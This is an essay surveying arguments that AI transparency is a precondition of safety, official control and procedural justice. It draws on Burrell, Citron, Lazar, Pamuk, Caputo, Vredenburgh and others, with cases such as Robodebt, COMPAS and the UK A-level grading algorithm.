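# Transparency of AI Systems as a Condition of Human Control, Safety and Procedural Justice

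## What opacity is, and the three arguments against it

An AI system is transparent when the people it affects, or those responsible for it, can get the information they need to understand that it is in use, how it works or why it gave a particular output. It is opaque when they cannot get this information or cannot make sense of it. Public agencies, banks and hospitals already use AI systems to sort applications, set priorities and estimate risks, and many of these systems are opaque to nearly everyone who deals with them. Critics argue that this is unacceptable in a democracy for three reasons: nobody can show that an opaque system is safe, the officials in charge of it do not really control it, and it does not treat the people it decides about justly.

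Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit. The agency runs her claim through software, and a week later she gets a refusal letter. She will want to know whether the agency had her income right and whether she can do anything about the refusal. The official named on the letter also needs to know why she was refused, since he must defend the decision if she appeals. An auditor will want to know how often the software is wrong, and about whom. The same questions arise when a bank uses software to decide on a loan. An answer that satisfies one of these people may be useless to another. The woman needs to know that the agency counted her sister's wages as her own. She can't learn this from the error rates by age and region that the auditor needs, and the auditor can learn almost nothing about those rates from her case.

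### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons an algorithm may be opaque: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the complexity of the algorithm itself. Söderlund's doctoral thesis on European Union law, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (2025), starts from the same division. The division matters because each kind of opacity needs a different remedy.

Some systems are opaque because the people who know how they work keep it secret. Companies rely on trade-secret law, confidentiality clauses and non-disclosure agreements, which can make even a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) a black box to outsiders, including regulators. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a fraud-detection rule would help fraudsters evade it, the training data may contain other people's medical records, and a competitor could copy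 what took years to build. But companies can also have bad reasons, and Söderlund notes that critics accuse them of using confidentiality to hide discriminatory or careless conduct. A court or legislature can in principle end this kind of opacity by requiring disclosure.

A disclosure order helps less when the obstacle is expertise, because the person who needs the information cannot read it even when it is available. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) found that programmers who turned welfare rules into code for American government agencies routinely changed the substance of the rules, in ways that the public, elected officials and the courts could not review. These programs were written by hand, without machine learning, and a competent programmer could have found the discrepancies, but somebody would have had to pay for the work. American courts decide how much procedure a person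 can claim by weighing its cost against its likely benefit, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Citron expected that an expert witness on the software would fail that test in an ordinary benefits hearing.

Complexity is the source of opacity peculiar to modern AI. The developer of a machine-learning model writes a training procedure rather than the rule the model uses to sort cases. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Anyone may then read the parameters, but no single one need correspond to anything like "income too high". Söderlund cites a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, which Zech and colleagues described in 2018. Trained on images from several hospitals, it had learned to associate pneumonia with marks specific to particular hospitals, such as metal tokens visible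 in the images. Full access to the parameters would not by itself have revealed this, even to an expert. Researchers have built methods for explaining such models, often with the help of a second algorithm. Söderlund points out that this delegates the inspection to another machine and leaves open whether the result deserves enough confidence.

The woman's refusal could easily involve all three forms of opacity, if the vendor keeps its model secret, the official has no technical training and the model is a neural network. Removing one would still leave the other two. Burrell's division does not obviously cover a simpler problem, which is missing records. According to Citron, the automated benefits systems of Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail, that is, no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. If nobody recorded the reasons, disclosure and technical expertise cannot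 recover them.

### What people can be shown, and which people

A request for transparency is incomplete until it specifies what should become visible. The most basic thing to disclose is that an agency or firm uses a system at all. People may not be told even this. Citron describes how courts entered default judgments against parents whom a computer had wrongly listed as owing child support, because the parents had never received notice. The second is the system's rules and data, including its intended purpose, the factors it considers and the source of its training examples. The third is the basis for a single decision, such as what in a woman's file led to a refusal, or what would have had to be different for her to succeed (a counterfactual explanation). Finally, developers and users can disclose the record of a system's tests and failures.

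A system may be opaque in one of these respects and not in the others. A neural network can have a long public record of tests even though nobody understands its inner workings, and a decision tree small enough to read in full may never have been tested. As a result, people discussing whether a system is transparent often mean different things by the word.

Who receives information about a system matters as much as what is disclosed. Söderlund finds that three European laws, on data protection, online platforms and AI, offer individuals rather little transparency and supervisory authorities a great deal. She thinks the authorities' access matters more for enforcement. She borrows the term "qualified transparency" from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale for this arrangement, in which a designated third party sees nearly everything and the public does not. It addresses most of the legitimate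 reasons for secrecy, since an inspector bound to confidentiality will not help fraudsters or competitors. But the woman with the refusal letter must then trust an authority that, Söderlund warns, may lack money, staff or independence from political and industry pressure.

It also matters who puts the information together. Readers with enough skill and time can draw their own conclusions from test logs, source code and internal minutes. An explanation is easier to follow but also easier to slant, and it comes from the party whose decision is in dispute. Somebody therefore has to be able to check whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that actually produced the output.

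The demand for reasons is older than the technology. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave consumers the right to learn what a credit bureau held on them and to dispute it, and 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitled applicants refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. In 2008, Citron applied the concern to government, arguing that automation had undermined both individual hearings and public debate over rules. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extended it to the scoring of people generally, arguing that regulators should be able to test scoring systems and that individuals should have a meaningful opportunity to challenge decisions based on them. In Europe, an independent expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group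 on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The group included the idea under the name "explicability" as one of four basic principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. It conceded that a model's output cannot always be explained, and asked in such cases for other measures, including keeping the system traceable and open to audit.

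### Fair procedure and rightful power

Much of this history concerns procedural justice, which is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision rather than the fairness of the outcome. Its psychological theory began in the 1970s with John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a lawyer. They put people through simulated legal disputes under different procedures and asked how fair the procedure had been. Participants cared about winning, but they also rated procedures as fairer when the parties could control the presentation of their own case, even though a third person made the decision.

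From 1976 on, Gerald Leventhal developed a broader list of rules. He proposed that people judge a procedure by whether it is consistent, free of bias, accurate, correctable, representative of those it affects, and ethical. Transparency is not on the list, and an automated system may do well on some of these rules. According to Citron, supporters of automation claim consistency as one of its advantages. But correctability requires some transparency, because the person who could point out a mistake has to know enough to see it. An opaque system might satisfy the other rules, but no outsider could tell that it did.

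Tom Tyler, a later psychologist in the same field, connected fair procedure with obedience. In his account, people accept decisions that go against them, and comply with the law more generally, when the authorities have listened to them, treated them with respect and shown themselves to be neutral. He and his colleagues also found that a chance to speak can make a procedure seem fairer even when it has no influence on the result. This finding is a concern for anyone who uses the theory to defend transparency, because an explanation with no substance might also make a procedure seem fairer.

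We should distinguish legitimacy, the rightful exercise of power, from perceived legitimacy, people's belief that power is rightful. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, follows a sociological tradition that goes back to Max Weber and uses "legitimacy" for the belief. He rightly notes that social media gave far more people the means to speak and organise, and the public still asked by what right a handful of firms set the rules. A system that works well can therefore fail to win acceptance. A system can also win acceptance it does not deserve, for example because its refusal letters are courteous and nobody knows its error rate. Surveys and experiments on fairness measure the belief, but whether the power is rightful depends on moral and political argument, for instance over the publicity requirement, the demand that members of a political community can determine whether power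 over them is exercised legitimately.

The woman either meets the legal conditions for the benefit or she does not, so there is a correct outcome, but no procedure is certain to reach it. The philosopher John Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice. Some hold that in such cases the fairer procedure is the one that gets it right more often, so they would prefer an opaque model that makes few errors to a clerk who explains decisions well but makes many. Others hold that people have a claim to take part in decisions about themselves, whatever the effect on the error rate. Anyone who objects to opacity in the name of procedural justice must either accept the second view, at least in part, or show that informed challenges catch enough mistakes to matter under the first.

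### The three arguments

In each argument, the premise in italics most needs evidence about machines, people or institutions. The other premises are largely matters of principle or definition.

The safety argument:

1. An organisation should put an AI system to a use that could seriously harm people only if it has good evidence that the system will not cause unacceptable harm there.
2. *Tests of a system's outputs cannot supply that evidence unless the assessors also understand how the system produces them.*
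3. The assessors of an opaque system lack that understanding.
4. Therefore an organisation should not put an opaque system to such a use.

The pneumonia detector is evidence both for and against the italicised premise. Testing it on more images from the same hospitals could easily have missed the fault, which supports the premise. But testing it on images from hospitals not used in training would have had a fair chance of exposing the fault without anyone looking inside the model.

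The control argument:

1. Officials who answer to the public must control the decisions that their agency takes with an AI system.
2. Officials control such decisions only if they can recognise a wrong output and overrule it.
3. *Officials can recognise wrong outputs only if they understand how or why the system reached them.*
4. Officials do not understand how or why an opaque system reached its outputs.
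5. Therefore officials do not control the decisions that their agency takes with an opaque system.

The official can check the decision without any insight into the software by opening the woman's file, applying the statute himself and comparing the results. This works less well when the output is a forecast, since no file contains the answer, and it assumes that the agency still employs people with time to do it. Citron reports that Florida reduced the staff of its family services department by 43 per cent after automating public benefits. She also observes that hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Officials who could recognise an error may therefore not look for one.

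The procedural-justice argument:

1. An agency or firm that takes a decision with serious consequences for a person owes that person a fair procedure.
2. A fair procedure gives the person a real chance to challenge the decision and have it changed.
3. *People cannot make effective use of that chance unless they can learn how or why the decision came about.*
4. People cannot learn this where the decision comes from a system that is opaque to them.
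5. Therefore an agency or firm that takes such decisions with an opaque system does not give people a fair procedure.

Citron supports the italicised premise. She argues that poor notice discourages people from asking for a hearing and makes the hearing less useful to those who get one. Abiri gives some reason to doubt the premise. He regards opacity as a defect of legitimacy, but where nobody can explain an individual output he accepts substitutes, including published principles for the system as a whole, short letters of reasons in plain language, and a predictable review by someone who responds to the objection. If the woman could put her whole case afresh to a person who ignores the software, she might win without learning how the software had assessed her. She would still need to know that there was a decision to appeal and which facts count under the law. The argument may therefore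 establish a duty to disclose the rules and the use of the system, but not the inner workings of the model.

All three arguments present transparency as a precondition. They claim that safety, control or fair procedure is impossible without it, but not that transparency is enough to guarantee any of them. An agency that publishes its source code and still makes terrible decisions shows that publication isn't enough, but it isn't a counterexample to these arguments. The safety argument would be refuted by a single clear case of an opaque system whose operators had produced good evidence of its safety.

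Even if transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient, it might still help by making it more likely that someone catches an error or stops a bad system early. That would be a legitimate reason for a legislature to require it. But the legislature would then have to compare its cost and effect with those of other safeguards, such as more testing or a better appeals office. If transparency were a precondition, no other safeguard could replace it.

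## The argument that explanations are owed to the public

The safety, control and procedural-justice arguments each concern someone close to a decision (the assessor, the official or the person refused). In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, a keynote paper for a 2022 workshop, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that anyone who uses a computational system to exercise power must be able to explain its use to the whole political community, including people the system has never affected. He treats this as a precondition, so good results do not excuse people who cannot give the explanation unless the stakes are overwhelming.

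In outline, the argument is this:

1. Computational systems, and AI in particular, create new relations of power and intensify old ones.
2. Exercising power over others is permissible, except where the stakes are overwhelming, only if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and rests on proper authority.
3. Power meets the standards of procedure and authority only if the community can determine that it does.
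4. The community can determine this only if the powerful can explain how they decide, including how they use their computational tools.
5. Therefore people who exercise power with such tools must be able to explain their use to the community.

### From power to publicity

For Lazar, one person has power over another if she can shape his prospects, options or attitudes and he cannot do the same to her. Software can concentrate this power. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, to inform decisions about detention before trial. In the past, people could influence such decisions across many jurisdictions only through the legislature or the courts. Now the chief executive of the company that owns COMPAS can do so by telling engineers to adopt one definition of fairness instead of another. The executive would have this power even if COMPAS were more accurate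 than judges and made only a small difference to each defendant.

Good ends are not enough to make such power permissible. Lazar says that even a wise and benign dictator gives his subjects a reason to overthrow him. Procedural legitimacy, in Lazar's sense, requires the powerful to stay within defined limits, apply rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, let people answer the case against them, and face removal if they fall short. Proper authority is the right to hold the power at all, which an impostor would lack even if he applied every benefit rule correctly. Lazar says this authority comes from authorisation by the people subject to the power, usually through democratic institutions.

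The argument depends mostly on its third premise, the publicity requirement. Lazar defends it partly on practical grounds, since nobody can hold officials to a standard without being able to tell whether they have met it. He also argues from equality. Social relations consist partly in how people understand them, so he thinks people who cannot tell whether officials treat them as equals do not stand in a relation of equality. Finally, he compares authorisation to consent. Consent has little moral force if the person does not know what she is agreeing to, and people who cannot see what they have authorised cannot sensibly withdraw their authorisation.

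The practical point is hard to deny, but the argument from equality is more open to doubt. A secretly impartial agency arguably does treat people as equals and only fails to assure them of it. If so, an auditor whom people have good reason to trust might provide that assurance.

Lazar's best example concerns authority. Suppose the residents of a town decide to appoint a thousand special constables to penalise littering. Software picks the constables at random and notifies each one in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. A genuine constable's order would give you some reason to obey and give bystanders a reason not to interfere, but this constable cannot show that she is one. Lazar concludes that the residents tried to give her authority and failed.

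The example is convincing, but it doesn't establish a duty to explain the software. A public register of names would restore the constables' authority without anyone learning how the program chose them. How the program chose would matter if most of the constables turned out to be friends of the mayor, because the residents authorised a random selection and would need some way to check that they had got one. How much people must be able to verify depends on what they authorised.

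### What the public must be able to check

Lazar goes through the components of legitimacy and authority and asks what an explanation would have to reveal about each.

| Subject | What the explanation must show | Lazar's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Which rules the system applies, and whether engineers altered them to suit the software | Robodebt, an Australian system that issued debt notices under an improper income-averaging rule |
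| Evidence | Which data the system uses, and which data developers trained it on | A person's browsing history should not affect her credit |
| Like treatment | Whether people who are alike in relevant respects get the same result | Compare two cases that differ only in race |
| Robustness | Whether a trivial change would have reversed the result | An engineer chooses arbitrarily between equally accurate models that favour different people |
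| Responsibility | What each person contributed to the outcome | Complex software makes it easy to hide who did what |
| Authorisation | An audit trail from the decision-maker back to the electorate | Platforms remove more material than copyright law requires |

Very little of this requires understanding a neural network's parameters. An agency that keeps proper records can answer questions about rules, data, responsibility and authorisation from its contracts, manuals and minutes. A tester can submit altered applications and compare the results to check whether the system treats like cases alike and, to a large extent, whether it is robust. Lazar says that the explanations he wants are already technically possible. The obstacles he has in mind are mostly secrecy and careless design.

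Lazar also argues that decisions should rest on the right reasons. A model may correctly predict that someone will suffer a bad outcome without showing whether it would be her own fault, which matters for some decisions. Where possible, he wants developers to build models in which they can identify what each feature contributes to the result. He also argues that a community governs itself less fully when it relies on models that even scientists do not understand, and compares such a community to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to prosper. The comparison seems unfair when a model has a good test record, because the community then has a reason to follow the model, while the person has no reason to follow the horoscope. Something is still lost if nobody can say which considerations influenced the decision. But Lazar accepts that legitimacy and authority come in degrees,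 so this loss need not make using the model illegitimate.

Lazar also limits the duty. The powerful don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to give an explanation when the community calls for it. Depending on the stakes and on what is feasible, they may often explain the system as a whole instead of its individual outputs. The explanation must enable a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the power is legitimate, but nobody has to tailor it to people who make no effort. This argument therefore gives only indirect help to the woman refused a disability benefit. Lazar considers the chance to see the evidence against oneself part of fair procedure, but the agency could satisfy the publicity requirement by showing the public that its system provides that chance. The individual right to explanation defended by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh would better support a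 claim of the woman's own, and Lazar regards that right as complementary to his argument.

### Reasons that concern the individual case

Some theorists demand more of public authorities. Abiri draws on Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, who hold that courts and agencies must connect each decision to the relevant facts and rules in a way the people affected can follow. On their view, publicity requires that a reason exist and that people have access to it. The reason must also concern the particular case. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and such drivers often speed.

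This creates a problem that disclosure cannot solve. Suppose a model recommends refusing the woman's claim because her file resembles those of earlier claimants who proved ineligible. The agency could publish the model, the data and the degree of resemblance, but the reason it gave her would still be similar to the one about sports cars. Lazar's concern with the right reasons also supports this objection, though he does not rule out statistical evidence in general.

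The three theorists' conclusions are more permissive than this suggests. They see no new problem where software takes over a step that nobody used to explain, such as matching a driver's face to the photograph on a licence. They would also allow an agency to use an opaque model if it publicly gives reasons for introducing the model and if people can appeal to a body that does not decide by machine learning. This is close to Lazar's view, which allows whole systems to be assessed. But it conflicts somewhat with the theorists' own starting point, because a claimant who does not appeal may never receive a reason specific to her case.

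### Human opacity, gaming and private firms

Zerilli and colleagues, whom Lazar cites, have asked whether critics of AI apply a double standard. People often do not know why they decided as they did, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. If legitimate power requires explanation, human officials might not meet the requirement either. Lazar thinks this view of human reasoning is too gloomy, but his more useful reply is that the public does not need to know an official's private motives, only what procedure she followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she gave, whether she treated like cases alike and whether she had the authority to decide.

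This answers the charge of a double standard by setting one standard for both, which means an agency may not have to explain how its model works internally either. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that legal rules requiring agencies to state their true reasoning have limited effect, because outsiders cannot easily see how human officials reason. There is still a good argument for examining software more closely than any single official. Caputo observes that correcting one biased adjudicator among thousands does little for the system as a whole, whereas correcting an algorithm changes every case it handles. An undetected fault in the algorithm can affect just as many cases.

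Another objection is that disclosure makes systems easier to game, for instance by businesses that want to rank higher in search results. Lazar concedes that secrecy can sometimes matter more than publicity, but he thinks the objection applies mainly to informing the people the system assesses. The community's representatives can receive the explanation in confidence, much as in Pasquale's qualified transparency. Armed forces, for example, should not explain their AI-assisted decisions to an enemy, but they should explain them in a secure setting to the people citizens have entrusted with oversight.

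The reply deals with gaming, but it weakens the publicity requirement. Citizens who are not allowed to see the explanation cannot determine for themselves that the armed forces are acting legitimately, only that a committee exists, has access and seems to do its job. That may be the best arrangement available for military targeting. It is harder to accept for welfare, where much of what officials might call gaming is compliance. Lazar notes that people need to know the rules to adjust their behaviour to them. If eligibility depends on income, a claimant who learns the threshold and reports her income honestly has not cheated. Secrecy is easier to defend when the agency relies on a proxy, such as the wording of an application, that people can change without becoming more eligible.

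For Lazar, whether the argument extends from governments to companies depends on what the company is doing. A welfare agency acts in the public's name. A platform that enforces copyright law acts on the public's behalf, since legislatures have delegated to it a task that a public authority could have performed. Lazar applies much the same standards to both, and extends them to platforms that govern areas of online life where the law is absent or unenforced. Most firms, however, only operate with the public's permission. They must be able to show that they have it, but the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to them. The argument is therefore weakest when applied to a company such as a bank that uses software to refuse loans. A legislature may still require the bank to give reasons, but it will need other grounds.

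Lazar also does not think that a platform can rely on its users' agreement to its terms. The data one person shares allows inferences about others who agreed to nothing, and consent means little without a reasonable alternative. Even if a well-run competitor exists, a badly run platform that relies on consent is using the competitor's expensive good conduct to excuse its own failings.

Abiri, who writes about perceived legitimacy, reaches a similar conclusion about platforms. Meta set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's power to people, because no political community wrote the rules. He proposes that legislatures, agencies or supervised industry bodies adopt the governing principles for AI models with large effects on speech, opportunity or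 legal outcomes, and revise them in public. Some of the evidence he cites also suggests how power can gain undeserved acceptance. Fu, Xu and Zhang found in 2021 that legal form alone made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even when the policies concerned online censorship and even without guaranteed rights or independent courts.

### Who gains from an explanation

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, agrees that governments must explain their use of AI, but argues that advocates of explanation have paid too little attention to who gains power from each kind of explanation. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of students it identified. According to news reports, the department revoked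 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It gave the students no evidence or grounds and did not explain how it used the tool.

Suppose the department had offered counterfactual explanations. It might have told a student that she would have kept her visa if she had left two phrases out of her posts. Other students could then have protected their visas by avoiding those phrases, but the government would have gained influence over what they write, and no one would have learned whether the policy was defensible.

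Pamuk thinks this exchange is typical. A counterfactual gives a person more power to get what she wants, but it also gives the state more power over how she lives. The designers choose which of many possible changes to recommend, and she cannot check whether they had her interests in mind. In Pamuk's hypothetical case, a child-protection system tells parents that they could recover their child by giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents have little choice but to obey, and Pamuk remarks that "empowering subjection is still subjection". Social workers give similar advice, but Pamuk answers that parents can question a social worker and plead their case. That is a strong reason not to let counterfactuals replace a conversation with an official, but only a weak reason to withhold them from parents who also get a hearing.

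Fuller transparency creates a different dependence, on experts. The State Department could publish its model's design and a list of the phrases that weighed most heavily. If the list included verses from the Quran, readers would suspect bias, but they would need specialists to tell them what the weights meant. The usual techniques for producing such lists use a simpler model that approximates the original, and somebody has to decide which parts to approximate closely. Officials often do not understand the systems they use and hire outside experts, frequently from the companies that built the systems. Pamuk concludes that transparency on its own mostly empowers these experts, although she grants that it is better than complete opacity.

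She proposes instead that officials give what she calls a system-level justification. They would have to explain and defend in public why they set the system up, what they designed it to optimise, how well it does so, and who gains and who loses from it. In the visa case they would have to say how they defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, whether the tool affects some nationalities more than others, and how they weighed wrongful revocations against missed sympathisers. Citizens could respond in hearings, in the press or by protest.

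Pamuk and Lazar both want to assess systems as a whole, but they disagree about the standard. Pamuk describes Lazar's approach as forensic, meaning that it checks conduct against existing norms. She thinks a new algorithm resembles a new policy, so citizens should decide politically what counts as fair. Her main example is the algorithm the British government used to assign A-level grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. These are school-leaving grades on which university places depend. The algorithm combined each school's past results with teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. According to Pamuk, the algorithm met all of Lazar's criteria, since ministers had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground.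 The public still condemned it as unfair, and two senior officials resigned.

This is not quite fair to Lazar, who requires officials to treat like cases alike. A strong student marked down because of her school's past results could reasonably say that they had not. He also wants the value judgements behind a system on the public record so that people can object to them. But Pamuk is right that no existing rule specified how the public should weigh grade inflation against the prospects of an able student at a weak school. She credits the government's explanations with letting people trace the harm to particular choices. The case cannot show how much the explanations mattered, because hundreds of thousands of families could see the grades for themselves. The algorithm was also not a machine-learning model, as Pamuk acknowledges, so the example provides little evidence about systems whose rules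 nobody can read.

Lazar would object to relying on justification alone. A justification can show that a decision was permissible but leave out how it was reached and who had the right to make it, and people may need an explanation most when the decision was unjustified. This objection is strong against any government that offers attractive aims in place of evidence. Pamuk's proposal partly answers it because she asks for facts about training and effects as well as aims, though someone must then check those facts.

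Her own example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrates the problem. The county uses a model to score the risk to children reported to its welfare service. It was unusually open, publishing data and methods, commissioning outside evaluations and letting a researcher watch staff at work. Researchers still disagree about the results. The model's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Another team found racial disparities in the predictions, and found that staff had reduced their effect by distrusting the predictions. Pamuk blames the continuing disagreement on the lack of a public justification from county officials in a forum accessible to the affected families. Such a forum would be valuable, but it could not settle whether the model is biased. The families would still depend on researchers for that, and the researchers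 depend on the county's openness. Pamuk gives good reasons to add political justification to transparency, but her cases do not suggest that it could replace transparency.

### When explanation becomes a burden

Caputo uses "scrutability" for how easily overseers and the public can understand what government does, and like Lazar he treats it as a precondition of accountability. He distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing who is responsible for it, and one can improve without the other. For example, in June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo reads the ruling as an attempt to make responsibility clearer. It may help voters know whom to blame for an agency's decision, but it will not help them understand the decision.

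His history of American administration since 1887 describes how courts and legislators, unable to judge the conclusions of expert agencies, repeatedly demanded records, reasons and disclosure instead. Each demand made particular decisions easier to review, but their accumulation made government slower and harder to follow. A recent revision of the limit on fine-particle air pollution changed one number, and it took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Such a preamble discloses a great deal but would probably still fail Lazar's test, because few reasonably competent citizens could use it. The same danger exists for AI, since federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact.

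Caputo proposes using AI to explain government. Agencies would keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of every model they use in a decision, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Citizens could question a chatbot about a proposed rule and trace its answers to the official record. AI might set out the choices in conflicts of value, such as how much privacy to give up for security, but Caputo would not let it settle them. He acknowledges that it is uncertain whether agencies and courts could carry out these proposals well. The chatbot also brings back the dependence that worries Pamuk, because the agency that wants the rule would control the explanation. The agency could stress the benefits and play down the drawbacks without lying. Caputo suggests that an independent body of experts could check samples of the chatbot's answers. Citizens would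 still be relying on experts, but at least these experts would not work for the agency.

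## The argument that explanations are owed to the person affected

A welfare agency could satisfy Lazar's publicity requirement without telling a claimant why it turned her down. An argument that the agency has wronged her has to start from her own interests instead of the community's. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues from those interests that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions they cannot avoid, whether software or a clerk made the decision.

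One of her main examples is a system for rating teachers. In 2009 Washington, D.C., set out to improve schools in which only 8 per cent of eighth-graders, aged about thirteen, performed at the expected level in mathematics. The city introduced IMPACT, a model built by Mathematica Policy Research, to identify weak teachers, and used its ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher who had seen colleagues dismissed, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Without an explanation, dismissed teachers could not check whether the model had mixed up their pupils' records, and those who kept their jobs could not tell what to do differently the next year.

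### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom a right limits what decision-makers may do. Because such limits are a burden, she sets three conditions for imposing one. The limit must protect an interest that is weighty, widely shared and under threat. It must be necessary, meaning that it protects the interest better than the alternatives would. The burden must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it. Necessity in this sense does not require that fair procedure be impossible without transparency. Showing that an appeals office sometimes protects the same interest would therefore not refute her, but showing that it usually protects it better would.

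She has in mind an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct by them, and getting mistakes or unfair decisions corrected. Planning depends partly on correction, since it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a post if you could lose it through an error that nobody would fix.

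This interest is weighty because managers and officials in large institutions set rules and punish people who break them, while knowledge of the rules and the facts is scattered among many staff. People subject to these decisions need some protection against arbitrary ones. Vredenburgh restricts the claim to institutions people cannot avoid, either because the institutions exercise coercive or manipulative power or because they distribute goods people can hardly do without. Punishment, for instance, is legitimate only if people had a chance to avoid it by following the rules. Competition for scarce places is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to learn the selection criteria.

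This argument applies to a bank that refuses loans if people need credit to carry out ordinary plans, so it covers the kind of case where Lazar's argument is weakest. How far it applies to hiring is less clear. People can avoid almost any single employer, but most cannot avoid looking for work, and Vredenburgh leaves open how many hiring decisions require an explanation.

### What the explanation has to contain

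Vredenburgh bases the content of the right on what people would use an explanation for. To comment on a proposed rule or contest a decision, they need what she calls a rule-based normative explanation, which states the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it or applying it as the institution did. To plan, they need a rule-based causal explanation, which states what people generally have to do to achieve the results that the rules reward. A lender, for example, would say what tends to make borrowers repay and which of these factors its rules favour. Vredenburgh prefers these general causes to counterfactual explanations partly because they encourage people to become better borrowers instead of merely looking like them. But if the lender relies on a crude proxy, an applicant could follow the advice, become a better borrower and still not get the loan.

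The obvious objection is that useful explanations would demand too much of institutions. A short explanation may leave out what mattered, and few people can use a detailed one. Fitting an explanation to each person might avoid both problems, but the institution would have to collect a great deal of information and document every decision in detail. Vredenburgh replies that institutions owe only a high-level description of their rules, and that people should have free access to experts and advocates who can help them use it. If the system is a neural network, engineers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether the two give the same outputs on new cases. If they do, the institution could keep using the neural network to make decisions and use the simpler model to explain them.

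The argument depends heavily on experts whose help is free to the people affected. Vredenburgh cites a pilot programme in Indiana that automated decisions about welfare eligibility. Claimants received denial notices for "failure to cooperate". According to Vi Simpson, a state senator, they could previously ring a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call. A caseworker who deals with many claimants can also spot a pattern of mistakes that no claimant could see alone. Sharing the cost of an expert among many claimants partly answers Citron's point that courts would not pay for a software expert in an ordinary benefits hearing.

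People can sometimes spot an error by knowing only a system's high-level rules. Australia's Robodebt system averaged income over the year, so someone who earned 26,000 dollars from January to June and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and therefore to owe money for benefits received in the second half. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigns had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without detailed information about their own cases.

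But this would not help the woman whose agency counted her sister's wages as her own. She could read an accurate statement of the income rule and never suspect the mistake, because the statement would not show which facts the agency had applied the rule to. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) describes a related gap, using an imagined risk-assessment system that rates anyone named Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend, whatever the other evidence. The name is so rare that a summary of the system's general rules would probably omit it, but it would determine the result for a defendant called Aloysius. To correct mistakes, people need the facts and rules used in their own case as well as the general rules. A caseworker with access to the file could often supply them, if the agency had kept a proper file.

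### Planning, trust and understanding

People have reasons to want an explanation besides correcting mistakes. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, sets the problem of mistakes aside by imagining GOV-1, a system that handles all applications for government jobs. GOV-1 chooses better candidates than any team of people or competing software could. Its decisions are fair and people trust it. Applicants can ask to be reconsidered without AI, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. However, nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to spend a year abroad or concentrate on her grades.

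Vaassen thinks GOV-1 undermines the student's autonomy, meaning her ability to shape her life through her own plans. On his account, a system is opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what causes its outputs. Knowing the causes means knowing what would change the output, so a person facing an opaque system never knows all the ways to influence it. Even if GOV-1 based its outputs mostly on things the student could not change, she would benefit from knowing this, because she could stop preparing for a career she was unlikely to have.

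The example makes a persuasive case for a duty to publish guidance about the system in advance, but not for a duty to give every rejected applicant individual reasons, because an explanation that arrives with the rejection may be years too late for the student. The guidance must also be usable. Telling her which nodes in a network cause a rejection would be accurate but no use to her. Vaassen wants people to know about patterns that hold across many applicants, and suggests that testers could find them by comparing inputs with outputs, without examining the model's internal workings. He regards it as an open empirical question whether they could do this reliably.

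Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base their argument on trust instead. Their main concern is companies that use customers' data in ways the customers could not have foreseen. The American retailer Target, for example, inferred from a teenager's online activity that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby clothes. People cannot fully consent to uses that nobody can yet describe, so when they share data they have to trust the company. According to Kim and Routledge, a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards gives an assurance of trust that nothing else can. They distinguish remedial explanations, which help people seek redress, from updating explanations, which help them decide whether to opt out.

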